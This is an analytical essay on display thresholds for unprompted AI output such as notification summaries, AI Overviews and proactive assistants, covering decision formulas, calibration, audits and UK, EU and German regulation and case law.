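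Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave an early account that researchers still build on. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that worked alongside Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something or look at the calendar. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. LookOut had learned to estimate this probability from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

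To choose between these options, Horvitz gives each possible outcome a value from 0 to 1. The values in this table are invented:

| | User wants help | User does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, the expected value of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*:

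- acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4*p*;
- asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1*p*;
- staying silent is worth 1 − 0.6*p*.

With these values, silence is best when *p* is below 29%, asking is best between 29% and 67%, and acting is best above 67%. A program that can't ask should act when *p* is above 40%, where the lines for acting and silence cross. In general, this crossing point is

*p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *G*),

where *C* is the cost of acting when the user doesn't want help (here 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4) and *G* is the gain from acting when the user does (1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6).

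The threshold depends on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else. Lowering the unwanted window's value from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the threshold from 40% to 60%. A larger screen lowers the threshold because the window covers less of what the user is reading. Being in a hurry also lowers it, because the user loses more when the program fails to help.

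LookOut let its users change the values or set the two thresholds themselves. This is more control than Google gives people over AI Overviews, and it matters because people differ in how bad an interruption or a mistake is for them.

Horvitz's *p* is the chance that the user wants help, and it leaves out whether the help is correct. This simplification was reasonable for LookOut because the program showed the user a draft appointment to edit and save, so a wrong date was visible when the user had a reason to check it. A notification summary doesn't give the user a similar occasion to check for errors.

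### Systems that predict acceptance

Later systems mostly consider whether a person will accept help, which is easier to measure than whether the person wants it. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studies GitHub Copilot, which suggests code when a programmer pauses, and measures the value of a suggestion in time. The programmer spends time waiting for the suggestion and checking it. Accepting it saves the difference between the time needed to write the code by hand after a rejection and the time needed to edit the accepted suggestion. If checking takes 6 seconds and accepting saves 20, Copilot should show the suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 30% (6 ÷ 20).

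This formula rightly treats checking as work, but the researchers could not predict how long checking would take. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation, so they predicted only whether programmers would accept a suggestion. In past data from 535 programmers, their method could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and the programmers had rejected 95% of those. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a newer filter of this type that takes into account each developer's habits and project.

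When Mozannar and colleagues used acceptance as a reward for choosing which suggestions to show, the method could favor fragments over complete pieces of code, and quality fell. Presumably fragments are easier to accept because they commit the programmer to less.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, separate the chance that a user needs help from the chance that the user would accept it. Call these *n* and *a*. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning an offer the user rejects, and *M* the cost of missing a chance to help. If the assistant speaks, its expected cost is (1 − *a*)*F*. If it stays silent, its expected cost is *a* × *n* × *M*. Speaking is cheaper when

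*a* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *nM*).

If false alarms and misses are equally bad and the user certainly needs help, the assistant should speak when the user is at least 50% likely to accept it. If the user is only 10% likely to need help, acceptance has to be 91% likely. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm and the user certainly needs help, 20% is enough.

PRISM also uses extra computing time when a decision is close. A fast model makes the first estimate, and a slower reasoning step follows only if that estimate falls near the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases.

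Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 recorded sequences of coding, writing and everyday computer use. About 23% of its offers were false alarms, compared with 28% for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model it had learned from, and 50% for an earlier model trained for the same task. PRISM still offered help in almost 99% of the cases that called for it. Human judges found slightly more false alarms, 26% for PRISM and 30% for DeepSeek-R1.

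One version of the formula in the paper inverts the fraction, which would make the assistant more reluctant to speak the more the user needed help. An appendix states that all reported results use this version, though this may refer only to one summary measure. The experimental results fit the correct formula better. When the researchers raised the penalty for a false alarm from a quarter of the penalty for a miss to 1.2 times that penalty, false alarms fell from 29.6% of offers to 23.2%. The inverted formula would have lowered the threshold for speaking.

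PASK, the proactive assistant built by Xie and colleagues, also weighs the value of help against a penalty for intruding. The weight on that penalty serves the same purpose as PRISM's cost of a false alarm. In a test on 100 real conversations, PASK's detection model responded suitably at 83% of the moments that called for help and stayed silent at 85% of the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% and 93%, so it rarely intruded but usually missed the chance to help.

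### A false statement can count as a success

These systems have made real progress on timing, but their scores are weak evidence that the help is accurate. In PRISM's main test, three language models voted on whether the user needed help and would probably accept it. Their votes matched those of human volunteers 89% of the time, but the volunteers were also judging need and likely acceptance, not accuracy. PASK's training rewards correct format and timing, and a language model also scores each intervention for plausibility, necessity and fit with the user's need, but there is no separate score for accuracy.

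Suppose an assistant notices someone walking to a bus stop and tells them that the bus leaves at 6:10, when it leaves at 6:02. The person misses the bus, but the assistant still does well if we measure only whether the person needed the information, whether it came at the right moment, and whether they gladly accepted it.

Some false answers would still lose points, because a judge may spot an obvious mistake and PASK's final test compares each response with a reference answer. But plausible errors are harder for a judge to spot, and they are also the errors a reader is most likely to believe.

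In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use separate models to decide when an assistant should speak and what it should say. A small model monitors a person's activity and calls a language model when its score reaches 0.5. The small model was trained on records of when a suggestion was appropriate or a user accepted one, and it improved the results of all 14 language models it was paired with. But it decides before the language model writes anything, so it can't take into account whether the suggestion will be right.

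### Adding the errors that nobody notices

A display rule for unprompted text needs to include the chance that the text is wrong and the chance that the reader notices. For a single output, let:

- *p* be the probability that it is right;
- *B* be the benefit to the reader if it is right;
- *H* be the harm if it is wrong and the reader doesn't notice;
- *d* be the detection rate, the chance that the reader notices an error in time;
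- *c* be the cost of the interruption;
- *w* be what the reader loses if the system shows nothing.

The system should show the output when

*pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*H* − *c* > −*w*.

The left side is the expected value of showing it. The reader gets the benefit if it is right, suffers the harm if it is wrong and goes unnoticed, and pays for the interruption either way. The right side is the value of silence. Solving for *p* gives the display threshold:

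*p*\* = ((1 − *d*)*H* + *c* − *w*) / (*B* + (1 − *d*)*H*).

The following numbers are illustrative. A correct output has a benefit of 1, and an unnoticed error has a harm of 5. In a chat, suppose the reader notices half of the errors, the answer interrupts nothing, and getting no answer has a harm of 0.5. The threshold is then (2.5 − 0.5) / 3.5, or 57%.

For an unprompted summary, suppose the reader notices one error in 20, the interruption reduces utility by 0.1, and silence doesn't reduce it because the original message is still there. The threshold becomes (4.75 + 0.1) / 5.75, or 84%. The summary could therefore have at most a 16% chance of being wrong, whereas the chat system could show an answer with a 43% chance.

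Changing one number at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| Situation | Display threshold |
|---|---|
| Chat answer | 57% |
| Same, but the reader notices only 5% of errors | 74% |
| Same as the chat answer, but silence costs nothing | 71% |
| Same as the chat answer, but with an interruption cost of 0.1 | 60% |
| Unprompted summary, with all three changes | 84% |

In this example, poor detection and the small harm done by staying silent each matter much more than the interruption itself, though people complain most readily about the interruption.

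The harm of an error matters more than any of these. If the harm of an unnoticed error is 0.2, as it might be for a wrong restaurant name in the summary of a chat about someone else's dinner, the threshold for the unprompted summary falls to 24%. If the harm is 50, as it might be for a summary of a medical result, the threshold rises to 98%.

The formula treats an error that the reader notices as harmless, but a person who catches a mistake in a chat answer still has no answer. If that counts as a loss of 0.5, the same as silence, the chat threshold rises from 57% to 60%. The formula also assumes that the reader wants the output. If only half of readers do, the average benefit is 0.5 instead of 1, and the unprompted threshold rises from 84% to 92%. A complete system would therefore need to estimate whether the reader wants the output, as PRISM does, as well as how likely the output is to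 be accurate.

The detection rate may not stay fixed either, because people may check less as a product improves. Suppose a better model makes 2 errors in 100 outputs instead of 10, but readers check less and catch only 5% of errors instead of half. They would then miss about two errors instead of five, which is still a worthwhile improvement but much smaller than the drop from 10 errors to 2.

### Reasons for a stricter standard

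The best-supported reason to require higher reliability from unprompted output is that people often miss its errors. People rarely open the sources behind an AI Overview, and doctors in a simulation missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts they reviewed, even though reviewing was their task. If phone owners caught errors as often as those doctors did, the threshold in the example would fall only from 84% to 79%.

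Users also often lose little when a system doesn't produce unprompted output. If a phone doesn't summarize three news alerts, its owner can still read the alerts. If Google doesn't show an overview, the links are still there, and people whose overviews disappeared in the field experiment were no less satisfied. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot a question and gets no answer has at least wasted the time it took to type.

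This reason fails for some proactive assistants. If only the assistant detects that a traveler is about to miss a connection, the traveler gets no warning when it stays silent. Setting the loss from silence to 1 in the unprompted example lowers the threshold to 67%. The reason also fails when software hides the original, as when a phone silences a message it has classified as unimportant. The display rule then also has to cover the decision to hide the message.

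Designers can overlook the consequences of silence because nothing appears on the screen. In *See, Foresee, Act*, Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026) built a shop assistant that predicts what will happen if it greets a customer, asks a question, gives information, recommends a product or says nothing. It picked the preferred action in 64% of 509 test cases, but only 48% when the researchers removed just the prediction for saying nothing. The scenes were mostly synthetic, and the preferred actions were labels written in advance, not based on what real customers did. Still, the result suggests that a system needs to estimate what silence would lead to, as well as having silence as an option.

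Reaching more people calls for a higher reliability threshold only if the harm from an error grows faster than the audience. If 100,000 shoppers read the same review digest, an error harms more people, but a correct digest also helps more people. The harm and the benefit grow together, so the threshold stays the same. Harm could grow faster than the audience when a false report of a president's death starts a panic.

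However, a large audience makes checking much cheaper per reader. Suppose the digest has a 10% chance of being wrong, readers notice one error in 20, and each unnoticed error does 0.2 units of harm, where one unit is the value of a useful digest to one shopper. With 100,000 readers, the expected harm is 1,900 units (100,000 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.2), so paying an employee to read the digest first is clearly worth it. For a summary that appears on a single phone, the expected harm is 0.019 units, which is less than the cost of any human check. Private notifications therefore need better models or automatic checks instead.

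### Reasons against

Most unprompted output concerns small matters. The typical lock screen summary is about dinner plans, a parcel or a school newsletter, and an error usually causes a moment of confusion. At a harm of 0.2, the example allowed a summary that was more likely wrong than right. That seems too lenient, since people would soon stop trusting such a feature, but it shows how little accuracy some output needs. Apple says in an older, undated page of design advice for app developers that people may forgive poor results from a complementary feature, but that poor results in a prominent place are likely to erode trust.

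A strict threshold also hides useful output. If a system holds back everything with an 80% chance of being right, it hides four correct summaries for every wrong one. In PRISM's test, the settings that reduced false alarms from 29.6% to 23.2% also increased the share of cases where the assistant should have helped but didn't, from zero to about 10%. Readers never see what a system withheld, so a company that hears only complaints about errors will tend to set the threshold too high.

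Another objection is that critics compare AI summaries with a perfect reading of the original. Human headlines can mislead too, and many people would never read a thread of 60 messages, so without a summary they would miss its content altogether. If missing it counts as a loss of 0.3, the threshold for unprompted output drops from 84% to 79%. This objection is good for long threads but much weaker for news alerts, because an editor has already shortened the headline and the phone's owner could read it in three seconds. An AI summary also keeps any mistake the editor made and could add a new one.

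The most serious objection is that people don't check chat answers much either. The 57% threshold assumed that chat users notice half of the errors, and there is little evidence for a number that high. In the experiments with misleading advice, people followed the advice about as readily when they had requested it as when it appeared unprompted. If users notice 5% of errors in both cases, the chat threshold rises to 74%, and the gap between the chat and unprompted thresholds shrinks from 27 percentage points to 10. The remaining gap comes from the harm of interrupting users and how little is lost by staying silent.

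Chat answers can also have higher stakes, since people ask chatbots about symptoms, contracts and debts. With a harm of 50, the chat threshold is 94% even at the optimistic detection rate of 50%, compared with 24% for a trivial notification. A rule that held all unprompted output to a stricter standard than all chat answers would therefore be wrong in many cases.

A stricter standard for unprompted output is justified when the stakes are the same as for a prompted answer, as with the news alert about the minister and a chat answer about whether she is resigning. People who read the alert on a lock screen have fewer chances to catch an error, and they lose almost nothing if the phone shows the original instead. But a company that can distinguish a medical message from a restaurant booking would gain more by setting different thresholds for those two than by setting one threshold for all unprompted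 output.

### Saying less

If a system's confidence in a summary is too low to show it, the system can offer something more limited instead. One of Horvitz's principles is to do less but do it correctly. When LookOut could not identify the day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

A phone could do the same with the rail contract story. Suppose the line "Minister to resign over rail contract" has an 80% chance of being right. With the values for an unprompted summary, showing it is worth 0.8 − (0.2 × 4.75) − 0.1, or −0.25, so the phone should not show it. The line "3 alerts about the rail minister" is less useful, with a benefit of perhaps 0.3, but it is almost certain to be right. If that chance is 99%, showing the line is worth about 0.15, which is better than both the risky summary and silence.

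The phone could also get the user's permission first, for example with a button that offers to summarize the alerts. A reader who presses the button is at least paying attention. Similarly, Apple's Photos app shows a person's pictures when face recognition finds a confident match, and prompts the user to confirm who is in them when the match is less certain. Such prompts work less well for text that arrives 50 times a day.

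### Why average accuracy is a poor measure

A display threshold applies to each output, but companies and auditors usually report an average. The average can look acceptable even when many outputs fall below the threshold.

Oumi found that AI Overviews answered 91% of trivia questions correctly. Suppose that a product has the same average accuracy, but 80 of every 100 outputs are easy ones with a 99% chance of being right, and the other 20 are hard ones with a 59% chance. The average is above the 84% threshold in the example, but each hard output has an expected value of about −1.46, compared with +0.84 for each easy one. Showing all 100 is worth about 38, and withholding the 20 hard ones raises that to about 67.

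Average accuracy, like a raw count of errors, ignores how much harm each error does. Imagine two products that each make 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. One makes them all in low-stakes messages, where an error does 0.2 units of harm, and the other in high-stakes messages, where an error does 50. They have the same accuracy, but the second does 250 times as much harm. An audit would reveal this difference if it reported accuracy separately for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, or if it weighted each error by its likely harm.

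### Why confidence has to be calibrated first

To apply a threshold, a system needs *p* for each output, but it has only a model's score. Scores are calibrated if they match how often outputs are right, so that about 90% of outputs with a score of 90% are right.

A miscalibrated score can make a sensible threshold harmful. Suppose a phone shows only summaries it scores as more than 84% likely to be right, and it gives one a score of 90%. If the score is accurate, showing the summary has an expected value of about 0.33. If summaries with that score are right only 70% of the time, the expected value is −0.83, but the phone will keep showing them because their scores are above the threshold.

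PRISM's experiments illustrate the problem for estimates of need and acceptance. With a model whose estimates had not been corrected, a plain 50% threshold had an F1 score of 81, compared with 70 for the formula based on need and 47 for a version based only on costs. The F1 score combines making the right offers with avoiding unwanted ones. Fu and colleagues blame poor calibration, which is plausible, but the formula would also have done badly if these runs used the upside-down version.

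They then applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen to make its probabilities match known outcomes. The average gap between predicted and actual rates fell from 21.5 to 12.2 percentage points for need and from 13.2 to 7.4 for acceptance. The benefit to users was smaller and less certain. False alarms fell from 25.2% to 22.9% of offers in one comparison, but only from 26.0% to 25.1% in another.

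A fixed threshold of 0.5, like the one Liu and colleagues use, does not avoid the problem. In Horvitz's framework, 50% is the right threshold only if giving unwanted help does as much harm as failing to give wanted help. Liu and colleagues also gave less weight in training to the moments that called for help, because these outnumbered the moments that did not. That tends to lower the scores, so a score of 0.5 may correspond to a real probability well above 50% that help is called for.

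Confidence scores need to be calibrated, but they also need to vary with the real chance of error. A model that gave every output in the earlier example a score of 91% would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its scores would not separate the easy outputs from the hard ones. Apple addresses both points by advising developers to check that confidence values correspond to the quality of the results, and then to set a threshold below which a proactive feature offers nothing.

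Checking a model's confidence scores against its actual accuracy takes a lot of work. A company can learn whether users accept a suggestion by logging their clicks, which takes almost no effort and helps explain why so many systems optimize acceptance. To learn whether a summary is accurate, somebody has to compare it with the original. Strict thresholds take the most data to check, because errors above them are rare. To confirm that summaries scoring 98% are right 98% of the time, and not 95%, a company would have to check roughly 300 of them. It would have to do so separately for each kind of message where the model might behave differently, and people are often least willing to let anyone read the messages with the highest stakes.

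## Laws and company practice: who checks when readers do not

Readers catch few of the errors in unprompted output, so most of the checking falls to the companies that produce it and to outside auditors, regulators and courts. Before anyone sees a summary, a company can choose topics, test the model and set the defaults. Afterwards, it can link to the original, check samples of what it displayed and correct mistakes.

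### Choosing which topics get output

Google says it shows AI Overviews where they add something to the ordinary results and where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It holds them back on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics". Xu and colleagues point out that Google does not publish the criteria, the thresholds or a list of the topics.

The audit's results only partly fit this policy. Overviews appeared for 7.5% of trending searches about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government, compared with 13.7% overall. But they appeared for 26.6% of health searches. Google may have decided that its health answers were good enough, since their claims had the best support of any category. It may also not count most health questions as sensitive, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

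The policy on rapidly evolving topics is also hard to see in the data. On April 2, 2026, when the Artemis II mission launched, 32.1% of trending searches produced an overview, more than twice the average. The launch was a developing story, although a less sensitive one than a shooting, and people may have typed more questions that day.

Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps but kept them for messages. The type of app is a poor guide to the stakes, because the same messaging app can deliver dinner plans and biopsy results.

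### Testing before release

Google claims that its AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", but it has not published an error rate for ordinary searches to support this.

The developers of the search engine for social scientists published their test, which is rare. Schott and colleagues instructed both models to mention every result, avoid interpretation and use only the information provided. GPT-4o mini still left out results and guessed at connections, so developers still have to check whether a model follows its instructions.

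Their test covered only ten searches. Even if all ten summaries had been correct, the test would have ruled out only error rates above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that fewer than one summary in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a company would have to check about 30,000 summaries and find no such mistakes. At a rate of one in 10,000, a product that displays 10 million summaries a day would still show 1,000 with dangerous mistakes.

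A test also becomes outdated when the company changes the model or, for search, when the web changes. For example, in June DuckDuckGo's software repeated a rabies hoax that no test in May could have included.

### Defaults and off-switches

Gmail users who turn off AI summaries also lose older features. Hawkins dislikes this all-or-nothing approach but concedes that a single switch makes sense for the many people who want no AI at all. Google could offer separate switches as well.

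Even a well-designed switch protects only the people who use it. Someone who has never noticed a wrong summary has little reason to look for the switch. It also does not protect the sender of a message or the person a summary describes.

In the United Kingdom, publishers now have more control over AI Overviews than readers, who still cannot turn them off. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's competition regulator, imposed rules on Google on June 3, 2026, and most of them took effect on December 3. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must let publishers withhold their pages from its AI features and must not rank those pages lower in ordinary results in return. Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

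### Linking back to the original

The British rules also require Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach it. One purpose, according to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), is to let users check whether the content is true.

Google objected that it already had good reason to credit its sources. It also warned that an earlier draft, which referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, could force it to display dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links. The CMA dropped that phrase, and the final rule lets Google take account of design aesthetics and the user's experience. This flexibility is sensible, since few readers would benefit from 30 links, but it makes a breach hard to define.

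The larger weakness is that people open a cited source on only about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. Better links make checking easier for people who already want to check. They would help most if each one led to the exact sentence behind a claim, because a reader could then check the claim in seconds.

### Sampling after release

Google told the CMA that its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons deal effectively with systematic factuality problems related to attribution. The CMA accepted that the buttons give Google useful information but noted that publishers can't see the data. However, the votes come from readers who noticed something, and a plausible error may get a thumbs-up. A random sample of outputs avoids this problem, and Google has everything it needs to take one.

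Outsiders have to work with much less.

| Auditor | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Public results pages for trending searches, and most of the cited pages | A sample of ordinary searches, personalized results, other locations and Google's display criteria |
| AI Forensics | Apple's model, through the tools for app developers | Real notifications, and the share of them that are ambiguous |
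| Agarwal and Sen | Volunteers' searches and clicks | A record of whether the volunteers ended up with correct answers |

Even public search pages took a lot of work to audit. Xu and colleagues built software that typed each search one character at a time and retried up to 20 times when Google asked for proof that the user was human. Because Google kept changing the code of its results pages, the software had to find each overview by looking for its icon. The resulting audit covered only 40 days and one location.

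They ask Google to publish accuracy targets for each category of search and to give researchers a data feed designed for audits. The feed would make audits routine, but auditors would still need to run some ordinary searches to check that it contained the same answers the public sees.

For notifications, a feed of people's private messages would be unacceptable. AI Forensics could test 200 real BBC headlines because they are public, but it had to invent its ambiguous messages. Apple could instead have a stronger model on each phone compare a small random sample of summaries with the originals and report only the totals. The checking model would miss some errors, and Apple would be auditing itself, but the results would be far more informative than complaints.

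### Correcting what people have already seen

A newspaper can correct a wrong story by amending the article and adding a note for anyone who returns to it. A notification can't be corrected this way because it disappears when the phone's owner swipes it away, and the owner has no reason to look for it again.

Apple may also not know what to correct, because summaries differ from phone to phone and outsiders can't see them. To send a correction, it would need a record of which phones had displayed the false summary, and collecting that record could reveal what people read. Each phone could instead keep its own record and check it against a list of known errors, but someone would first have to find the errors.

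Search answers are somewhat easier to fix, because the company generates them on its own servers. However, Google's text almost always changes from one day to the next, so removing one faulty answer does not prevent a similar one. Schott and colleagues avoided this by saving the summary for each search and showing the same text to later participants. A correction to a saved summary reaches every later reader, but an error also reaches every reader until somebody finds it, and saved answers go out of date.

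Several publishers wanted the CMA to make Google run a complaints process for correcting errors. The CMA refused because Google indexes several billion websites and might have to handle complaints about a large fraction of them. It said publishers can withdraw the affected page instead, although Google has until March 2027 to provide controls for single pages. Withdrawing a page is a poor substitute for a correction, since Google may write the next answer from someone else's page, and people who read the false answer never learn that it was wrong.

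### What the EU AI Act requires of a short summary

The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act require companies to identify AI output, but they do not require the output to be accurate. The rules are in Article 50 and began to apply on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain them, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Three duties could affect unprompted text:

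- Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can read.
- Organizations that use AI to write text informing the public about matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

The first duty suits chatbots. A summary on a lock screen does not converse with anyone, so it probably falls outside.

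The marking duty seems to cover summaries. Correcting grammar and translating are exempt, but summaries that change the meaning, style or structure of a text are not, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marks, which are technical signals such as invisible watermarks, from labels, which are notices that people can see. Marking therefore does little for the reader, since a phone could comply fully with the duty without its owner noticing any difference.

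Very short texts may not even carry a mark. Under the code of practice that accompanies the rules, companies need to watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 150 English words, according to Freshfields. The exemption is technically reasonable because a text watermark is usually a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and a ten-word line is too short to hold one. But it covers practically every notification summary, and it would have covered more than half of the AI Overviews that Pew collected in 2025, which had a median length of 67 words.

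Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* reports that the guidelines separately exclude single words, image captions and data labels. This exclusion is for content that people are not meant to interpret or act on, so it fits a notification summary badly.

Products on the market before August had until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output. Companies that fail to do so risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

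The duty to disclose AI text on matters of public interest would give readers a visible sign that the text is AI-generated. The Commission has designed an icon for this, which companies that sign the code agree to use unless they have an equivalent, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI generated content*. An AI Overview about an election arguably falls under this duty, since it informs the public and no human reviews it. A line about a minister on one person's lock screen is a weaker case, because nobody publishes it in the ordinary sense.

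It is also unclear who would have to disclose it. The Act places the duty on whoever takes responsibility for using the AI system and exempts people who use one privately. The phone's owner is therefore exempt, and Apple would have to add the label only if it counts as the user of its own system. Apple already labels news summaries, so the rule might change little for them.

### Whether Apple's model poses a "systemic risk"

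The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. According to The Decoder, AI Forensics argues that Apple's on-device model is a general-purpose model under the Act and might even fall under the stricter rules because so many people use it.

Apple's model almost certainly falls below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, which is more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. To reach the threshold with a 3-billion-parameter model, Apple would have needed about 560 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use for a model that small.

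The Commission can also designate a model because of its impact, and the number of users is one of the factors it considers. This is the more plausible route for Apple's model. One objection is that legislators meant the category for the most capable models and were not concerned with minor errors, such as a wrong line about dinner. Supporters of designation could reply that a small bias repeated on hundreds of millions of devices could do more harm than a powerful model with few users.

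Apple has not signed the voluntary code for general-purpose models, which is separate from the code on marking. AI Forensics also notes that Apple benefits from a two-year transition period. This period ends in August 2027 and covers models that were on the market before August 2025, so the newer models in iOS 27 may not qualify. If the stricter rules applied, they could require Apple to test for patterns such as the stereotypes AI Forensics found, but they would not set a maximum error rate for summaries.

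### Accuracy rules and competition rules

Most official action on AI Overviews concerns competition and publishers' income. The European Commission is investigating how Google uses publishers' content for AI, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of the company's yearly revenue. The Commission sent publishers a questionnaire due on August 28 (Stanciuc (2026), *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). Five French publishers' groups later submitted evidence from the July launch of AI Overviews in France (Rijo (2026), *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). A French press association has also asked France's competition authority to make Google pay for the content (Stanciuc (2026), *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

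These complaints may be justified, but winning them would not make the overviews more accurate. Google could pay every publisher fairly and still summarize their articles wrongly. The European Commission's decision in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found in July that Google's search rankings favor its own services, but it does not make the overviews more accurate either.

| Action | Whom it mainly protects | What it requires about accuracy |
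|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | People who may not know that a text is AI-generated | Nothing |
| CMA publisher rules | Publishers, and readers who want to see sources | Accurate attribution, and an explanation of how Google ensures and measures factuality |
| Commission investigation of AI content | Publishers | Nothing so far |
| Commission decision on search rankings | Services that compete with Google's | Nothing |
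| Munich court ruling | People and businesses that overviews describe | Liability for false claims |

The CMA came closest to regulating accuracy. In January 2026, it proposed that Google ensure and measure the factuality of its AI answers. Google replied that publishing such information would reveal secrets to competitors and be useless to publishers. In its final decision, the CMA removed the reference to factuality metrics. It reasoned that AI answers can never be completely accurate, that publishing numbers for Google alone could put it at a disadvantage, and that there was no evidence its answers were less factual than those of similar services.

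This reasoning makes sense for a competition regulator, because no search engine has an unfair advantage if all of them make the same number of mistakes. But their readers are no better off, and comparing companies does not show whether any of them is accurate enough.

Google must still publish an explanation of the steps it takes to ensure and measure factuality. The CMA's notice defines this as information that helps publishers decide whether to withdraw their content, so Google need not write it for readers. Google could describe a careful testing process without giving any results. The duty is only days old, and the CMA can change the rules if they prove ineffective. The CMA has told Parliament it is ready to take further measures, but the example it gave was payment for content.

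Competition rules can still affect accuracy indirectly. If good publishers withdraw their pages, overviews may have to rely on worse ones. Xu and colleagues also worry that publishers could lose visitors and produce less, leaving Google with more social media posts to summarize. More competition could help too, because people who dislike overviews could switch to another search engine. Writing for the digital rights group EFF, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Google Summaries Aren't About AI, They're About Lock-In* that Google's summaries serve mainly to keep people inside its own services, and encourages readers to choose alternatives. But competition rewards accuracy only if users can tell which service is more accurate.

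### Who is liable for a false statement

Courts have begun to address accuracy more directly. In June 2026, a court in Munich held Google liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). According to *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (Tech Times, 2026), the court treated the overviews as Google's own content, so they did not get the protection that search engines have when they only point to other people's pages. Google said it would appeal.

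Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the ruling, if it stands, could affect every service that writes answers from web pages. The reasoning arguably applies to notification summaries too, since Apple's software, not the BBC, chose the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself".

In the United States, Google failed in July to get a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck dismissed. The suit concerns false statements made by AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision lets the suit continue but does not establish that Google is liable. Courts have still issued relatively few rulings on such questions, as Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) notes, so it would be premature to treat the Munich judgment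 as settled law.

Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent errors and gives the people described a reason to look for them. A business that searches for its own name can find a false accusation that a thousand customers have believed. But the two publishers could sue because the falsehood was about them and they could see it. A wrong range for a liver test defames nobody. And if a phone's summary changes "he denies the theft" to "he admits the theft", the man will probably never see it.

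Liability could also make companies too cautious. Google might stop showing overviews about named people and businesses, including accurate warnings about scams, though readers would still have the links.

### Testing the companies' replies

Companies often answer criticism by saying that people don't have to use the feature. That choice is a safeguard only if users know the feature is on and can turn it off without losing anything else. Apple's notification summaries come fairly close to meeting both conditions, Gmail's summaries cannot be turned off without losing other features, and AI Overviews cannot be turned off at all.

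In the earlier worked example, the display threshold was 84% for an unprompted summary and 57% for a chat answer. A disclaimer alone would justify the lower threshold for the summary only if it raised the share of errors readers notice from 5% to 78%. The example's inputs were invented, but no study of labels has found an effect close to that size. A general warning is still fair to readers, and it is easy to add.

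Improved accuracy is the most convincing reply, because it helps people who never check. But the total number of errors falls only if the error rate drops faster than the product spreads. In Oumi's tests, the share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%, a drop of 40%. The share of searches with an overview rose from 18% in Pew's data to 42% in the later field experiment, or 2.3 times as many. For the same number of searches, this would mean about 40% more wrong answers (0.6 × 2.33 ≈ 1.4), along with many more correct ones. This is only a rough illustration, because the figures come from different groups of people and slightly different periods.

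Google told the CMA that wanting to give users a good experience already gives it an incentive to be accurate. That incentive applies only to errors that users notice. Publishing error rates would strengthen it. The CMA's worry about singling out Google is a good reason to require the same figures from every large provider, measured on a random sample of real outputs and reported separately for topics such as health. Companies could give regulators the confidential details and publish only the results.
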